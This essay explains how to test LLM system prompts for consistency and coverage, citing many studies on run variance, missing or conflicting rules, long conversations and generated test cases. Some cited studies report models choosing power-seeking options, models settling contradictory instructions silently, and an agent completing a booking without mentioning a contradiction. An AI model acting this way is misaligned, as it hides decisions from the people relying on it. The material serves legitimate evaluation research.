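Getting nearly the same overall score each time a whole test is repeated doesn't show that a prompt behaves consistently. *AgentLens*, a benchmark from the coding-assistant company Explyt, illustrates this. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on the model GLM-5.1 16 programming scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, for 32 test points in all. Over five runs, the agent's overall quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94.

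The automated checks on the same runs were much less consistent. Fifteen of the 32 points passed all five times and one never passed. The other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Podivilov and colleagues say the variation is concentrated in "a small set of unstable points", but that set is half the benchmark.

Both results can be true because independent failures largely cancel out. In each round, some unstable cases fail that passed last time, and about as many pass that failed. If a test runs N cases once each, and the runs are independent, the standard deviation of its pass rate is

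√(sum over all cases of p(x) · (1 − p(x))) / N

An agent with an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 500 SWE-Bench tasks would be as inconsistent as possible, yet its total score would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. That is not much more than the 1.8 points Bjarnason and colleagues measured for their most variable configuration. The formula gives a standard deviation of about 6 points for the pass rate when applied to the 32 points in *AgentLens*. The quality index averages the pass rate with five other scores, so the pass rate contributes about 1 point to the index's standard deviation.

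*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues at Apple, 2026) looks like evidence on the other side. The researchers tested agents on 258 scenarios that require reading images and using apps on a simulated device. They repeated the full test three times for two models. The standard deviations were 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi K2.6, and the ranking of the models did not change. They concluded that the variation is small.

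These figures are about the same size as those from SWE-Bench, and the two papers disagree mainly because they use them for different purposes. A variation of one point is harmless when the models range from 12% to 49%, as they do in *MM-ToolSandBox*, but it matters when two models are close. Claude 4.5 Opus led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 48.8% to 48.1%, and repeated runs of two other models can't show that this order would hold. Ma and colleagues also report only the totals of the repeated rounds, so we don't know how many scenarios changed from pass to fail. Totals are often enough for choosing between models, but repairing a prompt requires the results for each scenario.

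Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting a number that captures this alongside accuracy. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is

ICC = B / (B + W)

where B is the variance between the success rates of different questions and W is the variance between runs of the same question. An agent with a high ICC succeeds or fails mostly according to the question, while one with a low ICC is usually unpredictable. They ran questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that require tools, 64 times each. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search got 6.6% right with an ICC of 0.30, which means that 70% of the variance came from differences between runs. They call single-run results there "essentially unreliable". GPT-5 reached 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63.

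The ICC is a risky target for a prompt, though. A prompt that succeeds 99% of the time on every question has no variation between questions, so its ICC is 0, the worst possible value. The same prompt scores 0.96 out of 1 on the consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues, described earlier. Mustahsan and colleagues do warn that a low ICC can mean the questions are too alike in difficulty. For a developer, a list of successes per case is easier to interpret and comes from the same runs.

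### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A failure that occurs once in a million replies is too rare to find with any practical number of test runs. This hardly matters for a small shop, but Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, such a failure would occur thousands of times a day.

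In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests that are too small to contain any. A message that gets a harmless reply still has some probability q(x) of getting a harmful one, and this probability varies enormously between messages. Much of the danger often comes from the few riskiest messages. A larger deployment contains more extreme messages, and the researchers found that the highest q(x) grows in a regular way with the number of messages.

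To make a forecast, they estimate q(x) for every message in the test and convert it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln q(x))

The method plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of messages that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. The method then fits that line and extends it to the number of messages expected in deployment.

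Suppose, in a simplified example with just two points, that the tenth riskiest of 1,000 test messages has a failure probability of 1% and the riskiest has 5%. Their scores are −1.53 and −1.10, so the score rises by 0.43 when messages become ten times rarer. Extending the line at this rate gives −0.67 for the riskiest of 10,000 messages and −0.24 for the riskiest of 100,000. These scores correspond to failure probabilities of 14% and 28%, much higher than the test's maximum of 5%.

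Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

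In one experiment, researchers had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet these prompts and asked it two-option questions in which one option was bad, such as seeking more power. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of a bad choice under any prompt in a set of up to 90,000, with an average error of 0.05. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match behaviour in open conversation.

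The forecasts assume that future messages come from the same population as the test messages, so they don't cover situations missing from the test. The method also needs good estimates of very small probabilities. The researchers mostly computed these from the model's token probabilities for one specific harmful text. Without token probabilities, the tester has to sample. Running each of 1,000 messages a hundred times takes 100,000 runs. For the same money, the tester could run 100,000 different real messages once each and measure the average failure rate directly. The forecast is worth the cost mainly when a single failure would be very serious.

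Researchers have since looked for ways to measure rare failures with fewer samples. Liu and colleagues say that estimating a one-in-100,000 event by plain sampling may take about a million samples. Their method pauses a batch of unfinished replies at intervals, copies those that seem to be heading towards the failure and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weight of each reply so that the estimate remains correct on average. They use the model's internal activity to choose which replies to copy, but companies don't normally give customers access to it.

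Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method that requires only sending prompts and reading replies. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessively long output and obtained probabilities of it with as few as 200 evaluations. But their test prompts are strings of tokens generated by a mathematical procedure, not messages from users. They state that the probabilities are useful for comparing models under controlled conditions but are not estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

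## Why a prompt that works in some situations fails in others

More runs give a better estimate of p(x) for the messages a tester has tried. Customers will send other messages, and the prompt can fail on some of those almost every time. The refund assistant correctly answered questions about a jumper, a lamp and a kettle, but its prompt contains nothing about gifts, half-used items or customers who mention the crucial fact only in their fourth message. Such failures have several causes, which need different repairs. For example, adding a sentence fixes an omission but can make an overlong prompt worse.

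### Requirements nobody wrote down

Suppose the shop expects the assistant to tell customers to get proof of postage when returning an item, but the prompt's author leaves this out because it seems too obvious. Some replies will mention it and others won't, and both kinds follow the prompt. Yang and colleagues define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible".

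The researchers measured how often models meet a requirement that the prompt omits, using three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, from brainstorming by a model and from a model's analysis of faulty outputs. Human annotators helped select the important ones. Each test prompt contained a one-line task description and 10 of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A short program or a judge model then checked the outputs against all 20 requirements. A person who reviewed 1,095 of the judge model's verdicts agreed with 95.6% of them.

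Across Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average and by up to 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, probably because developers train models to do such things by default. It was 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about bad weather during a trip, which apply only to some inputs.

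Developers seem to put the wrong requirements in their prompts. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts even when the test prompt omitted them, so stating many of them may have been unnecessary. Only 14.3% of these requirements were conditional, compared with 40% of the full set.

A model is also less reliable at meeting a requirement by default than when the prompt states it. Across prompts, the rate at which outputs met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated ones. If someone rewrites the line about tone in the shop's prompt, the model may stop giving the advice about postage. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts between model versions, the rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o,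 outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

They found the same pattern in two more tasks, health advice and lesson planning, but the models reliably met only 25.1% of unstated requirements in those tasks. The 41.1% figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks and requirements.

Varied answers to the same message can alert a tester to an omission in the prompt, but some omissions produce no variation. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes ambiguous programming tasks for which a model's sampled programs all behave alike and are all wrong. In one simulation, this happened even after a clarifying question on between 37.3% and 76.5% of the tasks, depending on the version of the problem set. Similarly, when customers give only their purchase date, a refund assistant might count the 30 days from that date every time, and thirty runs would all agree.

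### Conditions that the tested inputs never meet

To follow a conditional rule, a model must judge whether the condition holds and then take the corresponding action. *Test, then Route* (2026) separates these two steps, and one of its examples sends messages that mention a refund to the billing department. The model can get either step wrong. Under the shop's rule on faulty items, the assistant must judge whether a jumper that "went bobbly after two washes" is faulty and, if it is, apply the one-year limit instead of the 30-day one. A trial with no doubtful faults doesn't test whether the assistant can make that judgement.

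The chance of finding such a problem by reading outputs depends on three probabilities. Let r be the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, v the share of those on which the output violates it, and d the chance that the reader notices a violation. Yang and colleagues calculate that finding the problem with probability P requires

N = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − r · v · d)

examples. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time and the reader notices every violation, a 95% chance of finding the problem takes 29 examples. Rarer situations need far more. If only 2% of the shop's customers ask about gifts, half of the answers are wrong and the author spots 80% of the mistakes, the author has to read 373 answers. This assumes that the author reads randomly chosen messages, and deliberately writing a few about gifts would be much quicker. But that requires thinking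 of gifts in the first place.

A model may not apply a conditional rule even when the prompt states it. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether models can apply a written content policy in the prompt. Scores fell when the policy contained exceptions and conditions instead of independent rules, and fell again when it introduced an unfamiliar framework. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 54.2%.

### Rules that conflict on only a few inputs

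The conflict between the refund prompt's rules on faulty and clearance items appears in only one of four situations. For an item that arrived two weeks ago, the prompt gives these results:

| | Ordinary item | Clearance item |
|---|---|---|
| Works properly | Refund | No refund |
| Faulty | Refund | Refund under one rule, no refund under the other |

If 5% of questions concern faulty items and 10% concern clearance items, and the two are independent, one question in 200 concerns a faulty clearance item. An author who tries a typical case for each rule will see both rules work.

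The assistant's reply probably won't reveal the problem either, because models tend to settle a conflict without mentioning it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) instructed models to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of replies. During ordinary tasks, only 7% of replies stated the incompatibility, 43% mentioned some tension, and half gave no sign of it. Agents also rarely mention conflicts. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), agents running on openly available models flagged or hedged the conflict in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received contradictory constraints for a booking, picked a cabin class and completed the booking without mentioning the contradiction.

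Such conflicts also exist in commercial products. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of agents' system prompts, found instructions in Claude Code both to always use and to never use a tool called TodoWrite. The product mostly works anyway, so nobody has an obvious reason to fix the conflict. *Arbiter* argues that the model that resolves a conflict cannot also detect it, which seems too strong given how often models recognised the conflicting personas when asked. *ConInstruct* (2025) also found that models, especially proprietary ones, detect conflicting constraints well but often don't flag them while working. Asking a model to list the contradictions in a prompt takes little effort and may reveal some that hundreds of customer replies would not.

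Models can also make more mistakes when a request involves several rules at once, even if the rules don't contradict each other. A customer might write, "My kettle broke after three months, and I'd also like to return the clearance coat." The assistant should offer a refund for the kettle but not for the coat. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of request on chatbots for 30 invented companies, with about 29 rules each. When a request involved a single rule, the error rates of five models ranged from 2.4% to 4.2%. When a request involved several of the same rules, the rates ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

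Some increase is inevitable because a request with more parts has more ways to go wrong. But the requests involved about 2.6 rules on average, and independent errors of 4.2% per rule would make only about 10% of the replies wrong. Length doesn't explain the gap either, because the longest quarter of the requests had nearly the same error rate as the shortest. Seven of the nine models in the full test had the most trouble with required checks, such as confirming an order number before discussing the order. The chatbots often gave the information before doing the check.

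These rates don't predict errors in ordinary traffic, because the researchers selected requests that were likely to expose failures. When a model wrote the test requests from the policy text alone, two of the chatbots failed only 4.0% of them, compared with 31.9% for the full method. The researchers also examined 1,000 human-labelled cases from real chatbots. The 47.6% that involved more than one policy were about three times as likely to contain an error.

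### Too many rules at once

Adding requirements until a prompt covers everything can make models meet them less often. Yang and colleagues found that when a prompt contained just one of their requirements, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

An average of 85% is low when a reply has to meet every requirement. If the 19 requirements succeeded or failed independently, a reply would meet all of them about 78% of the time at 98.7% each, but only about 5% of the time at 85% each. Part of the loss came from conflicts between requirements. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered the success rate of the other by more than 5%. For example, making a code explanation accessible to beginners conflicted with describing how the code handles errors. GPT-4o also became 81.3% less likely to use analogies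 and examples, though no obvious conflict explains the drop.

Newer models cope with more rules, but the decline continues. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as a word count, a closing sentence and lists of required and forbidden words. The table gives the share of essays that obeyed every rule for three of the models:

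| Number of rules | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

The share of perfect essays fell more than it would have just from having more rules to break. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably in the 40-rule prompts as in the 10-rule ones, about 77% of the essays (0.938⁴) would have been perfect, but only 24% were. The added rules were also mostly easier than the original ones.

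But all of Eliav's rules applied to every essay, while most rules in a refund prompt don't apply to most messages. The chatbots that Liu and colleagues tested had about 29 rules in their prompts and still answered over 95% of the single-rule requests correctly. The tasks and graders differ, so the comparison is rough, but the number of rules that apply at once probably matters more than the total number. Forty rules that each cover a different product may be fine, but forty rules about the style of every reply probably won't be.

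Other results vary too much to give a universal maximum number of instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews AgentIF, a test in which the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of instructions from real agent applications, and AdvancedIF, in which GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of dialogues. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) used much simpler rules, each of which replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The seven models tested, most of them small or inexpensive, could handle between 10 and 36 rules before the success rate fell to 50%.

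Yang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing which requirements to state. A prompt can omit what the model does anyway, which leaves fewer instructions to compete with the important ones. They tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with prompt optimisers, programs that try many versions of a prompt and keep the one that scores best. Two existing optimisers gave inconsistent results, with small gains on two tasks and a loss on travel advice. The researchers then gave one of them a separate score for each requirement, including those not in the prompt, and it raised the average score by 5.8 points. A new optimiser, which searched for the best subset of requirements to state, raised it by 3.8 points and cut the prompt's length by more than 40%.

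That gain was uneven, and with either method travel advice improved by less than a point. The benefit of separate scores may also be smaller than it looks, because each trial with them uses more of the budget. When Yang and colleagues gave the ordinary optimiser the same budget on the code task, it came within 0.2% of the version with separate scores, though it took 2.8 times as long. An optimiser can protect a requirement only if someone has identified it and can check it, so no optimiser would have added a line about faulty clearance items if nobody had thought of them.

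### Examples copied too literally

Developers often include sample questions and answers in a prompt to show the format or tone they want. The model continues the text that contains these samples, so it may copy their incidental details along with their format.

Suppose the refund prompt includes one sample where a customer returns a scarf after 12 days and the assistant replies that £18 will reach their card within five days. The model might then promise £18 to a customer who returns a £60 coat, or promise a five-day transfer that the shop can't guarantee. If every sample ends in a refund, the model may also be more likely to offer refunds in doubtful cases. An author who tests the prompt with messages similar to the sample is unlikely to notice these problems, because the copied details fit those messages.

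The author can check for copying by changing the scarf to a lamp and £18 to £31, then rerunning the same test cases several times each. If £31 appears in replies about coats, the model is copying the sample. Adding a sample that ends in a refusal may correct a bias towards refunds, but it also makes the prompt longer and gives the model more details to copy.

### Long conversations

So far, every customer has explained the whole situation in one message, but real customers often spread it over several. One might begin with "I'd like to return a coat", add that it came three weeks ago, and mention only later that it was a clearance item. If the assistant promises a refund after the second message, it has to retract the promise after the third.

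In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle information that arrives gradually. They split 600 complete instructions, from six kinds of task including coding, database queries and arithmetic, into small pieces. One problem asks when a boy will have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only when he'll be ready for the snowball fight. A second model played the user and revealed at most one further fact per message. The researchers ran ten conversations for each instruction and setting with each of 15 models, more than 200,000 in total.

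Splitting an instruction across several messages lowered performance by an average of 39% compared with giving the original instruction in one message. Every model got worse on every task. With all the pieces listed in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop.

The researchers split the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated conversations about the same instruction, so it reflects the model's better conversations. *Unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could usually still solve the problem but did so much less consistently.

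The definitions exaggerate this contrast for tasks with only right and wrong answers. If a model's successes drop from ten conversations out of ten to six, its 90th percentile score is still 100, so its aptitude hasn't changed, but its unreliability has risen from 0 to 100. Aptitude defined this way is closer to pass@k than to the average score a customer experiences.

Laban and colleagues attribute the problem partly to premature answers. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a full solution, and then relied too heavily on it when the user supplied new facts. They also gave too little weight to information from the middle of the conversation. Setting the temperature to zero helped little. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below the 93.0% it achieved with complete instructions.

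The simulated users were more orderly than real ones because they always supplied every necessary fact in the end. The researchers think they probably underestimated the problem as a result. However, the models had only a minimal system prompt, which did not tell them to ask questions before answering. The shop's prompt writer could tell the assistant to find out the delivery date and whether the item was on clearance before mentioning a refund. This would probably help, although the company chatbots failed most often on required checks.

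Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Training can also reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), it raised the accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%.

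Even if a customer gives all the facts at once, the assistant may gradually stop following its rules. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which the user set rules about the style or format of every reply. Between the first and last turns, average accuracy over 11 models fell by 26% with one rule, by 38% with three rules set at the start, and by 63% when the user added rules one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with one rule, 25% with three, and 40% when rules were added one at a time. Most of the other models were openly available and some were very small, so the averages are probably too pessimistic for a leading commercial model.

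A model can also stop following some rules in its system prompt as a conversation gets longer. Kutomanov cites a study in which Mistral Large 3 followed 73% of the prohibitions in its system prompt at the fifth turn but 33% at the sixteenth, while still performing every required action. In a long chat, the refund assistant might therefore break the rule "never promise a delivery date for the money" but still follow "ask for the order number". Software can repeat the rules near the end of the input. In an experiment Kutomanov describes, where rules were scattered through a dialogue, this raised the share of rules that models followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

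### What stronger models can infer

Stronger models fix some of these failures without any change to the prompt. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B. Because o3-mini dates from early 2025, current models probably meet more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome and let the model choose how to reach it. A developer who switches to a newer model can probably delete many lines about layout and politeness, if tests show that the output is no worse.

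But a model can't infer a decision that the shop hasn't made. It may offer a refund for a faulty clearance kettle because consumer law in many countries protects people who buy faulty goods in a sale, or it may treat the clearance rule as final. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt, and a more capable model will only explain its choice more convincingly. A model also can't infer facts outside the conversation, such as whether the shop extends its deadline at Christmas.

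A prompt's flaws can matter more when a model follows instructions more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* warns that GPT-5 follows instructions significantly better than earlier models but can struggle with vague or conflicting ones as a result. jc-aiwiki's *OpenAI GPT-5 prompting guide*, a set of notes on OpenAI's advice, describes a clinic's prompt that forbids booking without the patient's consent but also tells the assistant to assign the earliest same-day slot automatically. GPT-5 spends part of its reasoning trying to reconcile the two instructions. In the shop, if a customer reports that a clearance heater gave them an electric shock, a less literal model might overlook the clearance rule, while a more literal one might politely refuse the refund.

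## Building a set of test cases that covers the intended use

The person who wrote the refund prompt tried a jumper, a lamp and a kettle because those came to mind. To find situations that don't come to mind, a tester can work in a fixed order: state what the prompt is for, list its requirements, list the ways messages vary, combine these into scenarios, write or collect messages for each scenario, and state what an acceptable reply must do.

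Testers used structured lists like this before chatbots were common. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a grid that crosses language abilities with types of test. In a user study, practitioners with the grid wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

### From a purpose to a list of scenarios

The shop's statement of purpose might be "The assistant tells customers whether they can have a refund, and passes everything else to staff." The second half means that if somebody asks about a missing parcel, the assistant should pass the question to staff.

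Some requirements are already in the prompt, such as the 30 days from delivery. Others are known only to the staff who answer refund emails now. They might know never to promise a date for the money, and to ask when the item arrived if the customer hasn't mentioned it. A model can help list the requirements. *PromptPex* uses one to extract rules for the output from a prompt, and on 22 benchmark prompts, about 89% of the extracted rules were actually in the prompt. The remaining rules are useful too, because they show where the model filled a gap. For example, given a prompt for sorting news articles into categories, the model added a rule to output only the category's name, which the prompt hadn't specified.

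Next come the dimensions along which messages vary. Six might do for the refund assistant:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Item | ordinary, faulty, clearance, faulty clearance |
| Days since delivery | 10, 30, 31, 200, 400 |
| Information | complete, a fact missing, spread over several messages |
| Language | fluent English, halting English, another language |
| Length | one line, a long story |
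| Intent | honest, pushy, trying to trick the assistant |

The test set includes days 30 and 31 because mistakes are likely at the edge of a rule. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) describes a tool for writing data-access policies. The tool generates cases that are just inside a rule, just outside it, clearly outside it or ambiguous. An ambiguous case for the shop would be a parcel that the courier left with a neighbour on Monday and the customer collected on Thursday. Test cases for an agent need to cover further dimensions, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists several, including tool failures, outdated data, instructions hidden in outside material and delayed handovers to humans.

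Taking every combination of the six dimensions gives 1,080 scenarios, too many to write by hand. But only the item and the days since delivery determine whether the customer is due a refund, and those two have 20 combinations. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several people, handles such a grid with software that lists every combination, removes the impossible ones and applies the written policy to the rest to obtain the correct outcome. The software also checks that every attribute changes the outcome in at least one combination.

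If the shop has decided to treat faulty clearance items like other faulty items, ten of its 20 combinations should lead to a refund and ten to a refusal. This balance is useful because a prompt that refunds everyone would pass every test in a set where the right answer is always a refund. Anthropic similarly warns that a team that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

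The remaining dimensions don't need to be tested in every combination. The tool in *Sketch-based Access Control* starts from a baseline and changes one or two factors at a time. With the shop's six dimensions, that gives 94 scenarios: 1 baseline, 14 single changes and 79 double changes. This method will miss a failure that requires three unusual conditions at once.

### What an acceptable reply must do

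Suppose one of the messages is:

> hi the heater from your clearance bit gave me a shock when i plugged it in. had it since march. can i get my money back

The author might decide that an acceptable reply tells the customer to stop using the heater, does not refuse the refund, and passes the case to staff. Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Microsoft's *Build a prompt set and assertions for an eval* gives "Sounds professional and accurate" as an example of a statement that is too vague, and "Doesn't assign an owner unless the source names one" as a better one, because a reviewer can check it against the text.

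Hostile cases need equally concrete statements. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, one caller has lost a bank card and presses the agent to send a new one without first freezing the old one. The agent passes only if it freezes the old card before sending a new one. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference answer that passes all the checks, which proves that the case is solvable. If a leading model fails a case in all of many runs, the case is more often broken than difficult.

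The first version of these statements will be incomplete. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this problem criteria drift: people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. For example, the shop's prompt writer might notice after thirty replies that the assistant never asks whether an item is faulty before refusing a late return. The writer can add the missing requirement, but must then regrade the earlier replies, because otherwise the old and new pass rates would measure different things.

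*AI Evals*, a hamel.dev guide by two people who teach the subject to engineers, recommends reading about 100 varied conversations and writing tests for the failures found there, rather than starting with a huge matrix of imagined queries. For planned features, Anthropic instead recommends writing tests that define the behaviour before the agent can manage it.

For a prompt with a written policy, I would start with the list. The shop knows its rules before it reads any replies, and a shock from a heater may not come up in the first thousand conversations. But no list would have included the unasked question about faults. The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, since hamel.dev makes an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like. It also uses dimensions like those above to generate messages when there are no real ones.

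### Weighting by traffic and cost

The author now replaces the earlier guess about traffic with a count of the scenarios in last year's refund emails. The shop estimates what one bad reply costs in each scenario, and the author runs every case five times. All the figures are invented:

| Scenario | Share of traffic | Cost of one failure | Cases | Acceptable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary item, in time | 55% | £5 | 20 | 98% |
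| Ordinary item, too late | 17% | £30 | 20 | 95% |
| A deciding fact is missing | 12% | £15 | 20 | 80% |
| Working clearance item | 9% | £20 | 10 | 90% |
| Faulty item | 5% | £60 | 20 | 90% |
| Pressure or trickery | 1.4% | £50 | 10 | 90% |
| Faulty clearance item | 0.5% | £60 | 10 | 60% |
| Item that has hurt someone | 0.1% | £20,000 | 30 | 80% |

Of the 700 runs, 603 are acceptable, or 86%. Weighting each scenario's pass rate by its share of traffic gives a better estimate of the average in use:

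weighted pass rate = 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.17 × 0.95 + … + 0.001 × 0.80 = 93.9%

If the shares change, the author can recompute this total without running anything again.

Injury reports barely affect the weighted rate, however. If the assistant failed every injury report instead of one in five, the rate would fall only from 93.9% to 93.8%. But injury reports account for most of the expected cost. The failures in the table cost about £5,340 per 1,000 questions, and £4,000 of that comes from the single injury report.

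A random sample of 140 messages would have an 87% chance of containing no injury report at all, so the author has to write extra ones deliberately. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to divide a budget between groups of cases:

n ∝ W · S / √c

Here n is the number of cases in a group, W its weight, S the standard deviation of its results and c the cost of running one case. For pass-or-fail results, S is √(p(1 − p)). If all cases cost the same to run, the formula would give 51 of the shop's 140 cases to ordinary returns in time and less than one to injuries, because it minimises the error in the overall pass rate. If we multiply W by the cost of a failure, the formula minimises the error in the expected cost instead, and injuries get 93 cases. The table gives injuries 30 cases as a compromise between the two.

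Injury reports also need their own threshold. The shop might require a weighted pass rate of at least 95% and, separately, no failures on injury reports. hamel.dev similarly suggests one pass rate for checks that should block a release and another for problems the team can tolerate. Even if the prompt handled 30 injury reports without a failure, the rule of three would rule out only failure rates above about 10%, which is a poor guarantee when somebody could get hurt. It would be safer to have ordinary code look for words such as "shock" and "burn" and send those messages straight to a person.

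### Real messages, experts and past failures

Real messages are the only good source for estimating how much of the traffic each type of request makes up. They also contain spelling mistakes and lack details, while messages written by staff would be more correct and complete. Microsoft advises against using prompts that colleagues write, because they sound too clean. A new product has no logs, but it may have emails, support tickets or search queries. These come from a different channel, and people probably write longer emails than chat messages.

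A small random sample of logs misses rare cases, and complaints cover only the problems that users notice and report. Logs also don't contain the right answers, so someone who knows the policy has to add them.

Experts can supply those answers, as well as situations too rare to appear in the logs, but they are less good at imitating a confused customer. Past failures are the easiest test cases to collect. Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures make a great start, since early changes to a prompt tend to have large effects. But a set made only of past failures is a poor guide to average performance in use, and it leaves out problems that haven't occurred yet.

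### Cases written by a model

A model can write hundreds of test messages in minutes, but it tends to produce generic and repetitive ones when simply asked for test queries. To avoid this, hamel.dev recommends first choosing a combination of dimensions, such as "clearance, day 31, pushy", and turning it into a message in a second step.

*PromptPex* instead extracts rules from the prompt, writes an inverse rule that contradicts each one, and generates test inputs from both. One benchmark prompt asks for the part of speech of a word in a sentence, with a single tag as the answer. An inverse rule led to a test with the word "Play", which can be more than one part of speech. On all four models tested, inputs from *PromptPex* caused more rule-breaking outputs than inputs from a carefully written direct request to the same generator. Inputs from inverse rules caused the most.

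For the refund prompt, inverting the 30-day rule would probably produce a test message about day 31. But the judge model in *PromptPex* is given only the prompt and the output, so it can check whether the output obeys the prompt in form but not whether it is correct. A polite refund offer on day 45 would pass because the judge isn't given the date. *PromptPex* also handles only single inputs, not conversations. Its tests are best treated as a starting point, to which the prompt's author adds the correct answers.

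*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) generates whole scenarios from a policy document. For airline and retail agents, a model extracted 30 requirements and wrote a normal case, an edge case and a difficult but legitimate case for each, with eight personas to play the customer. Someone still has to read the generated cases, because, as *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) notes, a generated message sometimes lacks the features it was meant to have. A case meant to test day 31, for instance, has the wrong expected answer if the message says "about a month ago".

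A bigger problem is that generated messages differ from real ones. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 generated questions with 322 student questions for a Warsaw university chatbot that searches faculty web pages. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words (for example, "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?"), while the students' questions averaged 6.8 (for example, "Session end date?"). The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones. Every generated question could be answered from a single page, but almost half of the students' questions could not, so the generated set never tested whether the chatbot could decline to answer when it lacked the information.

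The best search method found the right page among its first five results for 89.6% of the generated questions but only 52.7% of the students' answerable ones. More generated questions wouldn't have helped, since a random 165 of them already covered 93% of the categories in the full set. Kucia and Gawlik also report that the ranking of the search methods reversed on real questions, but the gap there was about three questions out of 165, so a tie is the safer reading. The tie still matters because the method that scored higher on the generated questions took 1.7 times as long as its nearest rival and found no more pages for students. The students were answering a survey, which may have made their questions even shorter than usual.

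Generated cases can also be too hard. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found that in another search system, generated queries suggested that over 90% of searches needed extra help from a language model, but only 27.8% of real ones did. Real users typed short keyword phrases that matched the articles directly, while the generated queries used a richer vocabulary that matched them less well. Because generated cases can be too easy or too hard, developers can't correct the results by subtracting a margin. They have to compare the generated cases with some real ones, and Kucia and Gawlik suggest collecting 50 to 100 real cases before deployment.

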